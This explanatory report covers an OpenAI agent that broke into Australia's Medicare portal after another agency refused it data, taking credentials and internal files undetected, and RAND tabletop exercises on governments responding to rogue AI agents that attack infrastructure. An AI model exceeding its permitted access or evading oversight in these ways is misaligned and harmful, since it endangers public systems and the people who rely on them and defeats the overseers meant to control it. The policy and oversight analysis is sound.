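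The agent had first tried to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. When that failed, it broke into the Medicare portal. It had been denied information, not compute, and was only trying to answer a question. But the case shows how a refusal can shift an agent's efforts to a less well-defended target. The institute's staff could not have known from their own successful defence alone that the agent had succeeded elsewhere.

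The first account of the breach was also incomplete. OpenAI said in its email that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials (passwords or keys). Later in September, IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) listed credentials among what the model had retrieved, along with internal files and statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records.

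The breach stayed hidden without elaborate concealment because nobody was looking for it. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese ordered investigators to ask why government systems had failed to detect it. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the breach and said it should have handled its response better.

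OpenAI had also been free to decide whether to tell the government. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* says Australia now plans to make AI companies report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour, and to set up a regulator that can impose penalties. This would create a threshold where none existed, since companies would have to report an event before anyone agreed on how serious it was. It would not help with breaches the companies had missed.

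### How officials handled an unexplained attack

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises that RAND ran, beginning in spring 2025, in which players did not know who had attacked. The scenario was called Robot Insurgency, and the participants played senior American officials advising the president. Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and most of the rest were analysts, so the results are a rough guide to how a real government would react.

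The first half of each exercise began after a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted water, power and vehicles across the country. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading through computer systems worldwide. The agents' motive was unknown.

The participants favoured very different responses depending on whom they suspected:

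| Suspected attacker | Response that participants favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as around Taiwan |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI | Cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks and stop the AI spreading |

These responses were largely incompatible. If the United States was mobilising against China, it could hardly ask China to help lock down the world's networks. A rogue AI could benefit from this confusion even if it had not planned it, because the two countries best placed to cut off its compute would be preparing to fight each other. All four groups wanted a way to talk to China about a rogue AI, and the governments would have to set that up before a crisis.

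Delay was dangerous too. The participants said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them to act more aggressively. Uncertainty also pushes a cornered AI to attack early, so each side's secrecy could make the other more likely to act first.

The exercise made the problem easier because the organisers revealed the attacker after a week. A real government might spend months trying to identify the attacker and never get a definite answer. The scenario also began with deaths and widespread damage, so everyone agreed that there was a crisis. If an AI quietly acquired compute instead, officials might not even agree on that.

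Even after the participants learned that the attacker was an AI, they had trouble acting against it. They wanted to shut down only the most dangerous systems, but thought the government was poorly equipped to do so and would depend on the companies that made and ran those systems. They also wanted to know what the AI was trying to achieve and how to communicate with it, since it never contacted them.

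RAND found a similar dependence on companies in later European exercises. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments relied on whatever information the developer chose to share, and that international negotiations were too slow for the crisis. Australia was in much the same position that September.

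Participants in the American exercises also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening defences for critical infrastructure and military communications, preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles, and isolating data centres that might be compromised. If a rogue AI was running in some of those data centres, isolating them would deny it resources, and officials would have begun to corner it before they knew it existed or had decided what to do if it fought back.
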